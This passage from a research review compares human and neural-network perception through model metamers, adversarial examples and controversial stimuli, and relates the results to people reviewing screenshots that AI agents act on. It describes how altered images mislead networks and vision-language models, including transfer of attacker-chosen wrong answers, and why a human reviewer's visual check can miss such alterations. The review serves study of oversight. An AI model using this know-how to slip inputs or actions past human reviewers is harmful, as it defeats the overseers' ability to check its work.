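Moving the eyes doesn't entirely solve the problem, because people must also remember what they saw. In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026), 45 people looked freely around photographs for one to ten *fixations* (pauses of the eye on one spot). During a five-second break, an image generator made a new version of the scene from sharp information about the spots the person had looked at and a blurred copy of the whole picture. The second picture then appeared for a fifth of a second, and the person said whether it was the same as the first.

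People answered "same" for 29.4% of the generated pictures. A separate group of 12 answered "same" for 27.7% of versions based on randomly chosen spots. In a follow-up with ten people, the rate was 54.5% when the generator used both the blurred copy and the sharp spots, 45.8% with only the blurred copy and 8.4% with only the sharp spots. People seem to have relied heavily on the overall layout. Relying on layout is a poor way to check a web page, because a price can change while the layout stays the same.

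These rates would probably be lower for a reviewer with time to study both pictures. The researchers also left out photographs containing people, clocks or printed text because their generator handled these badly, so they tested nothing like a screenshot.

### How to build a metamer of a network

Researchers can read out everything a network does with a picture, which they can't do for a human brain, so they can search for the network's metamers directly.

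Suppose a network stage only averages two pixels. A natural image has the values 200 and 100, so the stage outputs 150. The search starts from noise, say 90 and 130, which average 110. Raising either pixel brings the average closer to the target by the same amount, so the search raises both equally until they reach 130 and 170. The stage now outputs 150 for both images, but the brighter pixel is on the left in the natural image and on the right in the new one. The new image kept this order from the noise because the difference between the pixels doesn't affect their average.

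The main study, by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used the same principle at full scale:

1. Run a natural image or sound through the network and record the activations $A$ at one stage.
2. Start a new image or sound from random noise, and record its activations $A'$ at the same stage.
3. Calculate the mismatch, $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$, and how a small change to each pixel or sound sample would affect it.
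4. Change the input slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, leaving the network itself as it is.
5. Repeat for 24,000 steps.

The match is never exact, so the researchers used a metamer only if it met two conditions. Its activations had to match the original's far better than those of randomly paired natural examples matched each other, which the researchers checked using a million pairs. The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the original.

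The researchers then asked people to name what they saw or heard, rather than whether the metamer looked the same as the original, which is the usual test in colour research. A network trained to name objects is supposed to ignore some things that people can see, such as which way a goldfinch is facing. But if it ignores only what is irrelevant to naming the object, people should still be able to name the object in its metamers.

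This test is more lenient than asking whether people can tell a metamer from the original. Someone who can't recognise a metamer could certainly tell the two apart, so a network that fails the lenient test would also fail the stricter one. Passing means little by itself. A network that discarded nothing would pass perfectly, because its only metamer of a picture would be the picture itself.

### People and networks on the same metamers

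Feather and colleagues first tested five standard object-recognition networks. At the time, four of them were among the top 11 on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses, so they weren't obviously bad models of vision. Twenty-two people took part online. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the person then chose one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a boat or a chair. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each of the 400 source photographs, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen the original.

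People easily recognised metamers from the early stages, because these closely resembled the photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance for the last stages, although the networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the originals. Most late-stage metamers looked like noise. People's errors had no consistent pattern, such as mistaking dogs for cats. A second experiment, with 21 people and five networks trained on larger image collections, had the same outcome.

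The researchers repeated the test for speech, with two networks and 20 listeners. Listeners heard two-second clips and typed the word in the middle of each, choosing from 793 possible words. Recognition again fell sharply at the late stages, where the clips sounded like noise. In a similar laboratory task, listeners had identified about 86% of words in natural speech.

The metamers' activations usually had correlations close to 1 with those of the original, and small variations in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise, so a poor search is an unlikely explanation for the unrecognisable ones. Starting the search from noise explains why these metamers look like noise in particular, but not why they lack what people need to recognise the object. If the late stages had depended on all of that information, the search would have had to restore it to match the activations.

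Feather and colleagues also tested whether training with labels made the metamers hard for people to recognise. *Self-supervised* networks learn without labels, for example by producing similar activations for two crops of the same photograph and different ones for crops of different photographs. Metamers from four such networks were little easier to recognise. Some networks' metamers were more recognisable at the middle stages, but recognition was still close to guessing at the final stage. Training networks on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, didn't help either. The 21 people in that experiment found the metamers as hard to recognise as those from standard training.

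### Changes that made metamers easier to recognise

Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained vision networks, and people recognised the metamers of every one significantly more often than those of standard networks. Training on images with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't have this effect. People still recognised metamers from the networks' late stages less often than natural photographs, and because they chose from only 16 icons, they could score well even on badly distorted pictures.

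The researchers tested whether adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise just by making them smoother. They added a preference for smooth pictures to the search for a standard network's metamers. This made the metamers easier to recognise, but not as much as adversarial training did.

Both speech networks begin with a fixed stage that imitates the inner ear by turning the sound into a map of how loud each frequency is over time. Training with adversarial changes to this map produced more recognisable metamers than training with adversarial changes to the raw sound.

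Reducing aliasing inside the networks also made their metamers easier to recognise. Feather, Durango and colleagues had already found this for speech metamers, except those from the deepest layers, in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). The later study added filters to AlexNet, an older vision network. Metamers from its middle stages became much more recognisable, but those from its final stages improved little. Aliasing thus accounts for only part of the mismatch.

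#### Why robustness is a poor guide

Developers often measure a network's resistance to adversarial examples, but this is only a limited guide to how recognisable its metamers are. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the two, which came mostly from the difference between networks with adversarial training and those without. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

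Feather and colleagues compared the filtered AlexNet with another version of AlexNet whose first stage was modelled on the visual cortex. The two were about equally resistant to adversarial examples, but 20 participants found the filtered network's metamers much easier to recognise.

The two tests ask about different sets of pictures. For a photograph $x$, let $P_{\text{same}}(x)$ be the pictures that a person can't tell from it and $P_{\text{class}}(x)$ the larger set to which the person gives the same label. Let $N_{\text{same}}(x)$ and $N_{\text{class}}(x)$ be the corresponding sets for a network, where "same" means matching activations at the chosen stage. Resistance to imperceptible adversarial changes requires

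$$P_{\text{same}}(x) \subseteq N_{\text{class}}(x),$$

so that any change a person can't see leaves the network's label alone. Passing the metamer test requires

$$N_{\text{same}}(x) \subseteq P_{\text{class}}(x),$$

so that any change the network ignores leaves the person's label alone. Neither condition implies the other. The useless classifier that gives every input the same answer meets the first condition perfectly. At its output, though, every picture is a metamer of every other, so it fails the second as badly as possible.

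The first condition concerns a model reacting to something an overseer can't see, and the second concerns a model missing something the overseer can see. A developer who reports only the first has said little about the second. Other common measures don't provide that information either. Metamer recognition had no significant correlation with how well vision networks handled unusual images, such as line drawings, or with how well they predicted brain responses.

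### Much of the mismatch is particular to each network

To test whether the networks all shared a way of seeing that works well but differs from people's, Feather and colleagues gave each vision network's metamers to the others. Other networks generally could not recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. They did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks, as people had.

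Across 219 stages from the vision networks and 144 from the speech networks, the stages whose metamers were hard for people to recognise were largely the ones whose metamers were hard for other networks. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities.

People might also have peculiarities of this kind. If each person's brain had its own, the experiments would have revealed a general property of recognition systems rather than a difference between people and machines. Nobody can currently test this, because a test would require detailed access to a person's neural responses. Feather and colleagues argue that such peculiarities aren't inevitable, since changes to training and design reduced them considerably. Their argument is reasonable for networks, but it doesn't settle to what extent people have them.

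If the peculiarities differ from network to network, then an image that matches for several networks at once should have fewer of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this by switching to a different network every ten steps of the search. If $N_i(x)$ is the set of metamers of $x$ for network $i$, the search is looking for a picture in the overlap,

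$$N_1(x) \cap N_2(x) \cap \dots \cap N_k(x).$$

They used groups of three or four networks and matched each at about 80% of its depth. Metamers for a group of four *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small filters all over an image, stayed recognisable, while those for a single network did not. Metamers for a group of adversarially trained convolutional networks looked natural, like reconstructions of the original photograph. The method failed to produce recognisable pictures with four standard vision transformers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures, but these scored low on recognisability.

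This supports the idea that the mismatch is largely particular to each network, at least for convolutional networks. But the method itself partly produces this result, because each added network further constrains the picture. With enough constraints, only the original would remain, whatever the networks had learned. The recognisability scores also came from other networks, not people. Feather and colleagues had found that networks' scores usually agree with people's, but they had not tested metamers made this way.

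The failure with transformers matters more for current AI systems because many of them use transformers to process images. The failure may mean that transformers share some invariances that other observers lack, or that the search works less well on them.

### Invariances that look natural

The metamer search can end up at images that look like noise because nothing keeps it near realistic pictures. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, avoided this by taking every candidate from an image generator trained on natural pictures, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. Their method scores a batch of candidates, adjusts the lists towards those that scored best and repeats. It needs less access to the network's internals than the metamer search does, because it doesn't have to calculate how each pixel affects the network.

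Suppose researchers want to know what a network's "cup" output ignores. They start from a picture that activates it strongly, then give each candidate picture two scores. One score is higher the more the candidate differs from the starting picture at a chosen stage, which may be the pixels themselves. The other is higher the closer the "cup" output stays to its original level. A metamer has to match every activation at a stage, but here only one output has to match, and only roughly. In one test on 77 outputs, the activation fell by 34% on average, while the pictures differed from their originals more than two unrelated photographs typically differ from each other.

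The stage at which the pictures had to differ determined what changed:

- At the level of pixels, the search mostly changed brightness and contrast.
- At a middle stage, it mostly changed texture and colour.
- At a deep stage, it tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people sorted such pictures into 12 categories. They recognised those from an adversarially trained ResNet50 more often than those from a standard one, as with metamers. But recognition for the adversarially trained network was best when the search changed the pixels and got worse at deeper stages, while recognition for the standard network improved with depth, so the gap narrowed. A version trained against a different kind of adversarial change did not show the decline, although other networks, rather than people, judged its pictures.

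It's hard to say how much of the recognisability is due to the networks. The generator strongly favours natural-looking pictures, so it could hardly have produced the static that Feather and colleagues found. But that makes the pictures more relevant to oversight, because a reviewer is much more likely to come across something like them. An output that stays the same for one cup or three is fine for finding cups, but it would be a problem if an agent used it to check an order. The picture would look ordinary, so the reviewer would have no reason to suspect that the agent hadn't registered the quantity.

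### Letting people's answers guide the search

All of these methods start with a network and test how people respond to what it ignores. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) instead used people's answers to find the limits of what they notice. Eight participants kept their eyes on a central point while small pictures appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees away. They saw an original and an altered version, then one of the two again, and said which it was. The program made the alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. This process settles at the size where participants have a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row. If $p$ is the chance of one correct answer, then $p^2 = 0.5$, so $p \approx 0.707$.

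The researchers still used a network, an adversarially trained ResNet50, to determine what kind of alteration to make, and altered pictures along features from its early, middle or late stages. People needed larger changes before they noticed alterations to early-stage features. This was true whether the researchers measured the change in pixels or with three other measures of image similarity. The threshold for early and middle features rose by about 40% between 4 and 12 degrees from the centre of gaze, while the threshold for late features changed much less.

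Kamao and colleagues conclude that people and the network are less well aligned at the early stages. Feather and colleagues found the reverse, since people could easily recognise metamers from early stages but not those from late stages. The results are compatible because the two studies measured opposite kinds of mismatch. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that people notice but the network does not respond to, and these build up as the network discards more information. Kamao and colleagues measured changes that the network responds to but people overlook, and the early stages of a network respond to a great deal of fine detail. A reviewer can therefore be less sensitive than a model to one kind of change and more sensitive to another.

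The search covered only three features at each stage, in both directions, so it explored a small part of what people might overlook. Other features could give different results.

### From noise to screenshots

A late-stage metamer looks like static, so a reviewer who found one in a log in place of a screenshot would investigate. An agent would not come across one by chance, because each takes thousands of steps of deliberate search to produce. The experiments prove that a mismatch exists, but they don't measure how often ordinary inputs trigger it.

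The mismatch may not appear on ordinary inputs. Feather and colleagues note that networks often make judgments similar to people's about natural images and sounds, but can behave very differently on inputs unlike those they were trained on. An overseer who has agreed with a model on a thousand normal screenshots therefore has good evidence that it handles normal screenshots, but much weaker evidence that it relies on the same things as the overseer, because networks that ignore very different things can agree on all thousand. The difference would matter when something unusual appears on the screen, which is also when the overseer's check is most needed.

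None of these experiments tested a current vision-language model. Most of the networks were image classifiers trained to assign each picture to one of 1,000 categories, and this training gave little reward for keeping any other information. A vision-language model has to answer questions about text, positions and quantities, so it probably has to keep more of the picture. Feather and colleagues suggest that training on several tasks might reduce the mismatch, but this is a prediction, and the poor results for groups of transformers are a reason not to assume it is correct.

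Cakiroglu and colleagues came closest with image pairs that become identical when resized. But those pairs are metamers of the preprocessing, so they don't show what the model has learned to ignore. To test that, researchers could look for different images that produce the same activations at the point where the image-processing part of the model passes its results to the part that writes the answer. They would need access to the model's internals, which outsiders have for models with published weights but usually not for the leading commercial ones.

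## Adversarial-example experiments with human participants

The two main explanations for why people normally ignore the alterations in adversarial examples are that models use patterns people don't use at all, or that people respond to the same patterns so weakly that the rest of the picture almost always determines their answer. In either case, people would still call a slightly altered picture of a dog a dog, so researchers have had to find more sensitive tests than asking what a picture shows.

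### Patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from *non-robust features*, which are patterns that help predict what a picture shows but that a tiny change to the picture can reverse.

Suppose that every photograph of a cat contains a faint pattern over 10,000 pixels, which makes each pixel one brightness level lighter or darker than it would otherwise be, and that photographs of dogs contain the reverse pattern. If brightness also varies at random by about 20 levels from pixel to pixel, nobody would see the pattern. But a network can combine all the pixels. Let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$ relative to the average, and let $s_i$ be 1 where the cat pattern is lighter and −1 where it is darker. The feature

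$$f(x) = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_i s_i x_i$$

is about 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the random variation shifts it by only about $20/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.2$. Its sign is therefore an almost perfect guide to the animal. But an alteration with ε = 2 can lower $f$ by 2, which is enough to turn a cat's 1 into a dog's −1.

Let $y$ be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. In simplified form, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if

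$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0,$$

and robustly useful if this still holds after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

In the example, the first quantity is 1 and the second is −1, so the pattern is useful but not robust. The shape of an ear that stands out from the background by 100 levels would be both useful and robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

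To find out whether real image collections contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They chose a random new label for each picture, then altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", for example. A new network trained on these pictures reached good accuracy on ordinary pictures with correct labels. Because the training labels were random, the visible dogs and cats could have taught it almost nothing about them. It must have learned from the alterations, which therefore contained patterns that real cats and dogs have.

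They also made training pictures that contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with some resistance to adversarial examples, even though the training included none.

These experiments are good evidence that networks can use patterns people ignore, but they don't show why people ignore them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) mentions two possibilities, that human eyes are not sharp enough and that people cannot take in fine patterns spread over a whole picture. The patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes some non-robust features as responding to small patterns that seem meaningless alone but are linked to patterns people recognise. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't rely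 on non-robust features.

### Pictures seen for a fifteenth of a second

If people respond weakly to the same patterns, the effect should be easiest to detect when they are unsure what they saw. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore showed 38 people pictures for only 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by bursts of visual noise. For each picture, participants chose between two answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

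The researchers altered the pictures to mislead ten networks at once, with ε = 32. They added a stage to each network that imitated the blur of human peripheral vision, so that the alterations would not depend on detail that people cannot see.

Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested pictures with the same alteration flipped upside down before it was added. The flipped alteration has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks not used to make the pictures, the original alterations worked 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

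People made more errors with the original alterations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. It appears to use the same data, since the group sizes match.

In another part of the experiment, both answers were wrong. A person might see an image of an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of categories, people chose the targeted answer more than half the time. Poor image quality can't explain this bias, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was statistically significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

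With unlimited time, people generally gave the right answer. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit and found an error rate of 13.5% with the original alterations and 8.9% with the control. They caution that changes this large may simply hide parts of the animal that people need to see.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess the machine's answers. Many of the pictures were *fooling images*, which are meaningless patterns or static that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. One was a round golden blob that the network called a bagel.

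In eight experiments with a total of 1,800 people, most participants guessed the machine's label more often than they would have by chance. In one experiment people simply said what each picture looked like, and the results were similar. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify pictures.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. The original paper mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance, which counts someone barely above chance the same as someone who always agrees. The table adds the average agreement for seven of the experiments.

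| Pictures | Choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, with the machine's second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with one altered corner | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
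| Objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The experiment with 48 labels shows how much the two measures can differ. Someone guessing at random would match the machine on one of the 48 pictures on average. The original method counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one, so 45% of people guessing at random would appear to agree. None of the 335 real participants in the two versions of this experiment matched the machine on half the pictures.

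Even so, 10% is well above 2%, so Dujmović and colleagues changed the alternatives to find out where the remaining agreement came from. For a picture with a bright orange curve, which the network called a volcano, they offered "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have such a curve. Agreement averaged 28.5% over ten pictures, where guessing would give 25%. With random alternatives for the same pictures, it averaged 49.8%. People had apparently been using colours and shapes to rule out unsuitable labels, while the network was more than 99% confident in one label out of 1,000.

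The researchers chose competing labels that seemed tempting, so 28.5% is probably an underestimate of how much the pictures resemble the machine's labels. Their test with newly made static avoids this problem. People saw three pictures of static alongside photographs of real examples of a category, and chose the picture that best matched the category. They did no better than guessing, and no single picture was matched to its category significantly more often than chance.

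Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* it: a cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. Their participants, like a classifier, had to pick the best label from a list. A reviewer, however, asks what the picture shows and has no reason to consider which wrong label it faintly resembles.

Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could guess the machine's label for pictures in which every pixel is slightly altered, such as a picture of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon. They suggest that the limits of human eyesight and of displays may be the reason. Dujmović and colleagues reply that some adversarial images differ in colour or pose, and that people see these differences clearly but disregard them.

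### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested alterations closer in size to the panda's, with ε values of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a particular kind of object. Since both versions came from one photograph, people couldn't choose based on its obvious content. They could look for as long as they liked.

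They ran three such experiments, each with a different comparison.

| Participants | The two versions | Question | Preference for the version that networks favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat altered to be more cat-like to networks, and the same cat altered to be less so | Which is more like a cat? | 3 to 5 points above half |
| 396 | A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and the same photograph with that alteration flipped left to right | Which is more like a cat? | 5 to 7 points above half |
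| 389 | A photograph altered towards "cat", and the same photograph altered towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? In other blocks, which is more like a truck? | 5 to 7 points above half |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that combine all four values of ε. Each experiment used four categories or pairs of categories. The preference was reliably above half in all twelve cases, and it grew with ε.

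The three designs compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the first, the alteration might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The second compares an alteration with its mirror image, which has the same strength and statistics. But pictures with the unflipped alteration looked more distorted, which might have led people to choose them, though an extra experiment indicated that it had not. In the third, people answer opposite questions about the same two pictures, so someone who always picked the more distorted one would score exactly 50%. However, these questions can seem absurd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

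For oversight, the size of the effect matters more than its existence. At ε = 2 in the third experiment, people chose the version that networks favoured on 52% of trials, while a separate network not used to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%.

Suppose that an observer responds to the alteration on a fraction $q$ of trials and guesses on the rest. The observer then makes the predicted choice with probability

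$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+q).$$

A rate of 52% gives $q = 0.04$, and a rate of 85.3% gives $q \approx 0.71$. In this simple model, people responded to the alteration on about one trial in 25 and the network on about seven in ten. Inattention probably lowered the human figure somewhat, because a person who isn't looking is right half the time.

The photographs that biased people most tended to be those that most affected a separate network, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29. So people and networks do share this sensitivity, as the second explanation predicts, but the networks' responses poorly predict which photograph will influence a person.

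Another 396 people compared alterations from a convolutional network with alterations from a network based on self-attention, the mechanism that transformers use. They chose the self-attention version 60 to 63% of the time. Those alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges. A less direct comparison of the two networks found no reliable difference.

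#### Why a small preference is not a warning

When Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants one altered picture at a time, they made relatively few errors in naming what was in it, even at ε = 16. A reviewer also sees a single picture, with no second version to compare it with, and hasn't been told which wrong category to look for.

A single reviewer could not do even the easier task reliably. If each person has a 52% chance of picking the right version and they all answer independently, a majority vote would need about 1,700 people to be right 95% of the time.

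Adversarial examples pose the reverse of the problem with late-stage model metamers, which look like static to a person but not to the network. With an adversarial example, the person sees an ordinary picture and the network responds to something else. If the exact model input were stored, a reviewer would spot a metamer at once but not an adversarial example, because the alteration in the stored copy would look like a little noise at most.

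Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a bias too weak to matter for one person could still have a reliable effect across a large population. They tested only categories of objects, so it is unknown whether altering an image could, for example, make a politician look more trustworthy.

### Alterations that do change what people see

The alterations in these experiments came mostly from ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared them with alterations from adversarially trained networks. The study's 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

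Image alterations generated using the ordinary network had very little effect on people, but alterations of the same size generated using an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of their answers. When the researchers designed alterations to steer people toward a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Results changed little when viewing time varied between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so short viewing times do not explain them.

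These alterations were larger than those in the side-by-side experiments. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to the picture rather than the change to each pixel. With pixel values $\delta_i$ on a scale of 0 to 1, the limit was

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le 30.$$

Each picture had 150,528 values, so a perturbation of total size 30, spread evenly, would change each value by $30/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.077$, or about 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Some pixels could change much more if others changed less. People can still recognise a picture after random noise of this total size is added, and two unrelated photographs typically differ by more than four times as much.

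Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns that a tiny change can reverse. Changing its answer then requires altering features that people also use, such as outlines and textures. This fits the finding by Feather and colleagues that people recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily. The match is incomplete, since people typically needed an alteration about twice as large as a similar network did for their answers to change as much.

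The same kind of alteration can also help people. *L-WISE* (2024) used a network to strengthen the features of each picture's correct category, which helped people categorise the pictures more accurately.

#### When the original label no longer fits

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that alterations can mislead people even at ε = 8 when the pictures are tiny and the alterations target a robust network. They trained the most robust network to date on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten categories, but it still mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 altered pictures.

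Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then labelled those 2,629 pictures. The researchers judged that the original label no longer fitted 727 of them. In 39% of these (about 280), most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. These pictures appeared to show a different animal or vehicle after they were altered. Some of the rest of the 727 showed nothing recognisable.

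Assuming people would label the remaining 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%. That figure is probably optimistic, and it is based on three people who knew the study's purpose. But the result agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' finding, using altered digits, that limiting pixel changes does not guarantee that a picture keeps its meaning.

If an altered picture of a horse looks like a deer to everyone, it is debatable whether anybody has been fooled, because "deer" may be a fair description of the picture, though not of the animal photographed. A reviewer who opened the picture would agree with the model, and only information from outside the picture could show that something is wrong.

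### Why the same picture misleads several networks

Adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning a picture made to mislead one network also misleads others that its makers never had access to. Ilyas and colleagues explain that networks trained on similar pictures learn many of the same predictive patterns, so reversing a pattern affects them all. According to *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025), pictures made with one vision-language model have also led others to give wrong answers that the attacker chose. Transfer is another reason a second model may not catch the first one's mistakes.

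Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for features people would recognise in what alterations from different networks have in common. An alteration from one network looks like noise. The researchers averaged alterations of the same photograph from 270 networks so that each network's peculiarities would mostly cancel out. The average often showed the outline of the original object, such as a shark, with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the photograph weakens the features that identify the shark.

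Participants looked at amplified versions of these averages, without the photographs, and chose from 20 categories. They identified the original object 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. So at least part of what transfers between networks is information that people can use. But people needed amplification and an average over hundreds of networks to see it, and someone opening a screenshot has neither.

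Images that fool many networks may still not fool people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images that misled at least nine of ten networks, which were confident and mostly agreed on the label. When people were offered tempting alternative labels, they chose the networks' label less often than chance. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on an image's label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

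### Pictures that divide two models

Two models can label ordinary photographs correctly for different reasons. For example, people tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could separate pets from wild animals partly by the traces a camera leaves in the image, and its answers to ordinary photographs would match a person's.

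*Controversial stimuli* are inputs made so that two models give different answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, searched for pictures that one model labels as one thing and a second model as another. In its simplest form, the score they maximised is

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x)\,\},$$

where $p_A(7 \mid x)$ is the probability that model A gives to picture $x$ being a 7, and $p_B(3 \mid x)$ is the probability that model B gives to its being a 3. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. If both models are confident that the picture is a 7, the second probability is close to zero and so is the score.

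When two models label a picture differently, a person's answer can't match both, so it counts against at least one of them and may count against both. Researchers don't have to assume a correct label in advance, which avoids the problem that Bartoldson and colleagues ran into. If one model matches people's answers more often, that shows only that it is closer to people on pictures the two models label differently.

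Golan and colleagues tested nine models that recognize handwritten digits against the judgments of 30 people, and seven models that recognize small photographs against the judgments of 60. Participants rated how likely each category was to be present, so they could rate every category as unlikely. Pictures designed to make two ordinary classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless, which counted against both models. The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned what pictures in each category look like, as well as or instead of learning to tell the categories apart. But no model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

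*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that digit-like pictures steered people's answers to the intended digit more successfully when two networks disagreed about the picture than when one network was unsure about it.

#### Robust networks against each other

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four of the strongest adversarially trained networks, two of them transformers. Earlier pictures that robust networks disagreed about had often been unrecognisable, so the researchers used an image generator trained on photographs. They made 1,008 pictures from eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between the labels of the two networks that disagreed about it.

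Each network predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another of the networks. The majority answer of other participants predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

People had to choose one of the two labels, so one network was right and the other wrong every time. The average score across the four networks therefore had to be 50%, however human-like they were. None of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. The agreement among participants is more informative, because it means that the pictures weren't simply ambiguous and that robust networks were confidently giving answers most people rejected.

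A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The researchers had still chosen pictures on which robust networks disagree, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

The findings of Gaziv and colleagues and those of Reznik and colleagues are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Gaziv and colleagues showed that a robust network can be used to find changes that affect people, and Reznik and colleagues showed that such a network can also place the boundary between two categories where people would not.

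### People and vision-language models

Nearly all of these networks were classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A current computer-use agent reads text, follows instructions and can answer that it is unsure, so the percentages don't directly apply to it. In an early comparison by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the 2,629 pictures that their network had got wrong, while the three people averaged about 64%. The pictures were tiny, and the researchers had made them to mislead a different network, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would handle an attack on itself.

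In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026), participants saw the same altered picture and exact prompt that a vision-language model had received. They drew boxes around the objects the prompt asked for, making 2,976 judgments in total. For the Qwen model, altering the picture and the prompt together was the most effective approach overall, although altering the prompt alone did as well on one type of scene. A reviewer who sees only the screenshot would miss any changes to the prompt that helped mislead such a model.

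Participants could also reject a task because the picture or prompt was unclear. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) similarly adds a "Cannot tell" button to its recognition test, because a forced choice would count lucky guesses as recognition once an alteration has destroyed most of the information. Most of the earlier experiments had no such option. Adding one would make them more like real oversight, where a person who can't make out a screenshot can refuse to approve the action.

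## Behavioural tests comparing current models with people

Metamers and adversarial examples are inputs built to expose a difference between models and people, and most experiments with them used much older networks than the models that agents now run on. Working agents also mostly process ordinary photographs, charts and screens. Researchers have now compared many current models with people on pictures not altered to mislead either. They found a gap there too, although it is shrinking quickly on some tasks, and models do better than people on a few.

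### Whether two observers make the same mistakes

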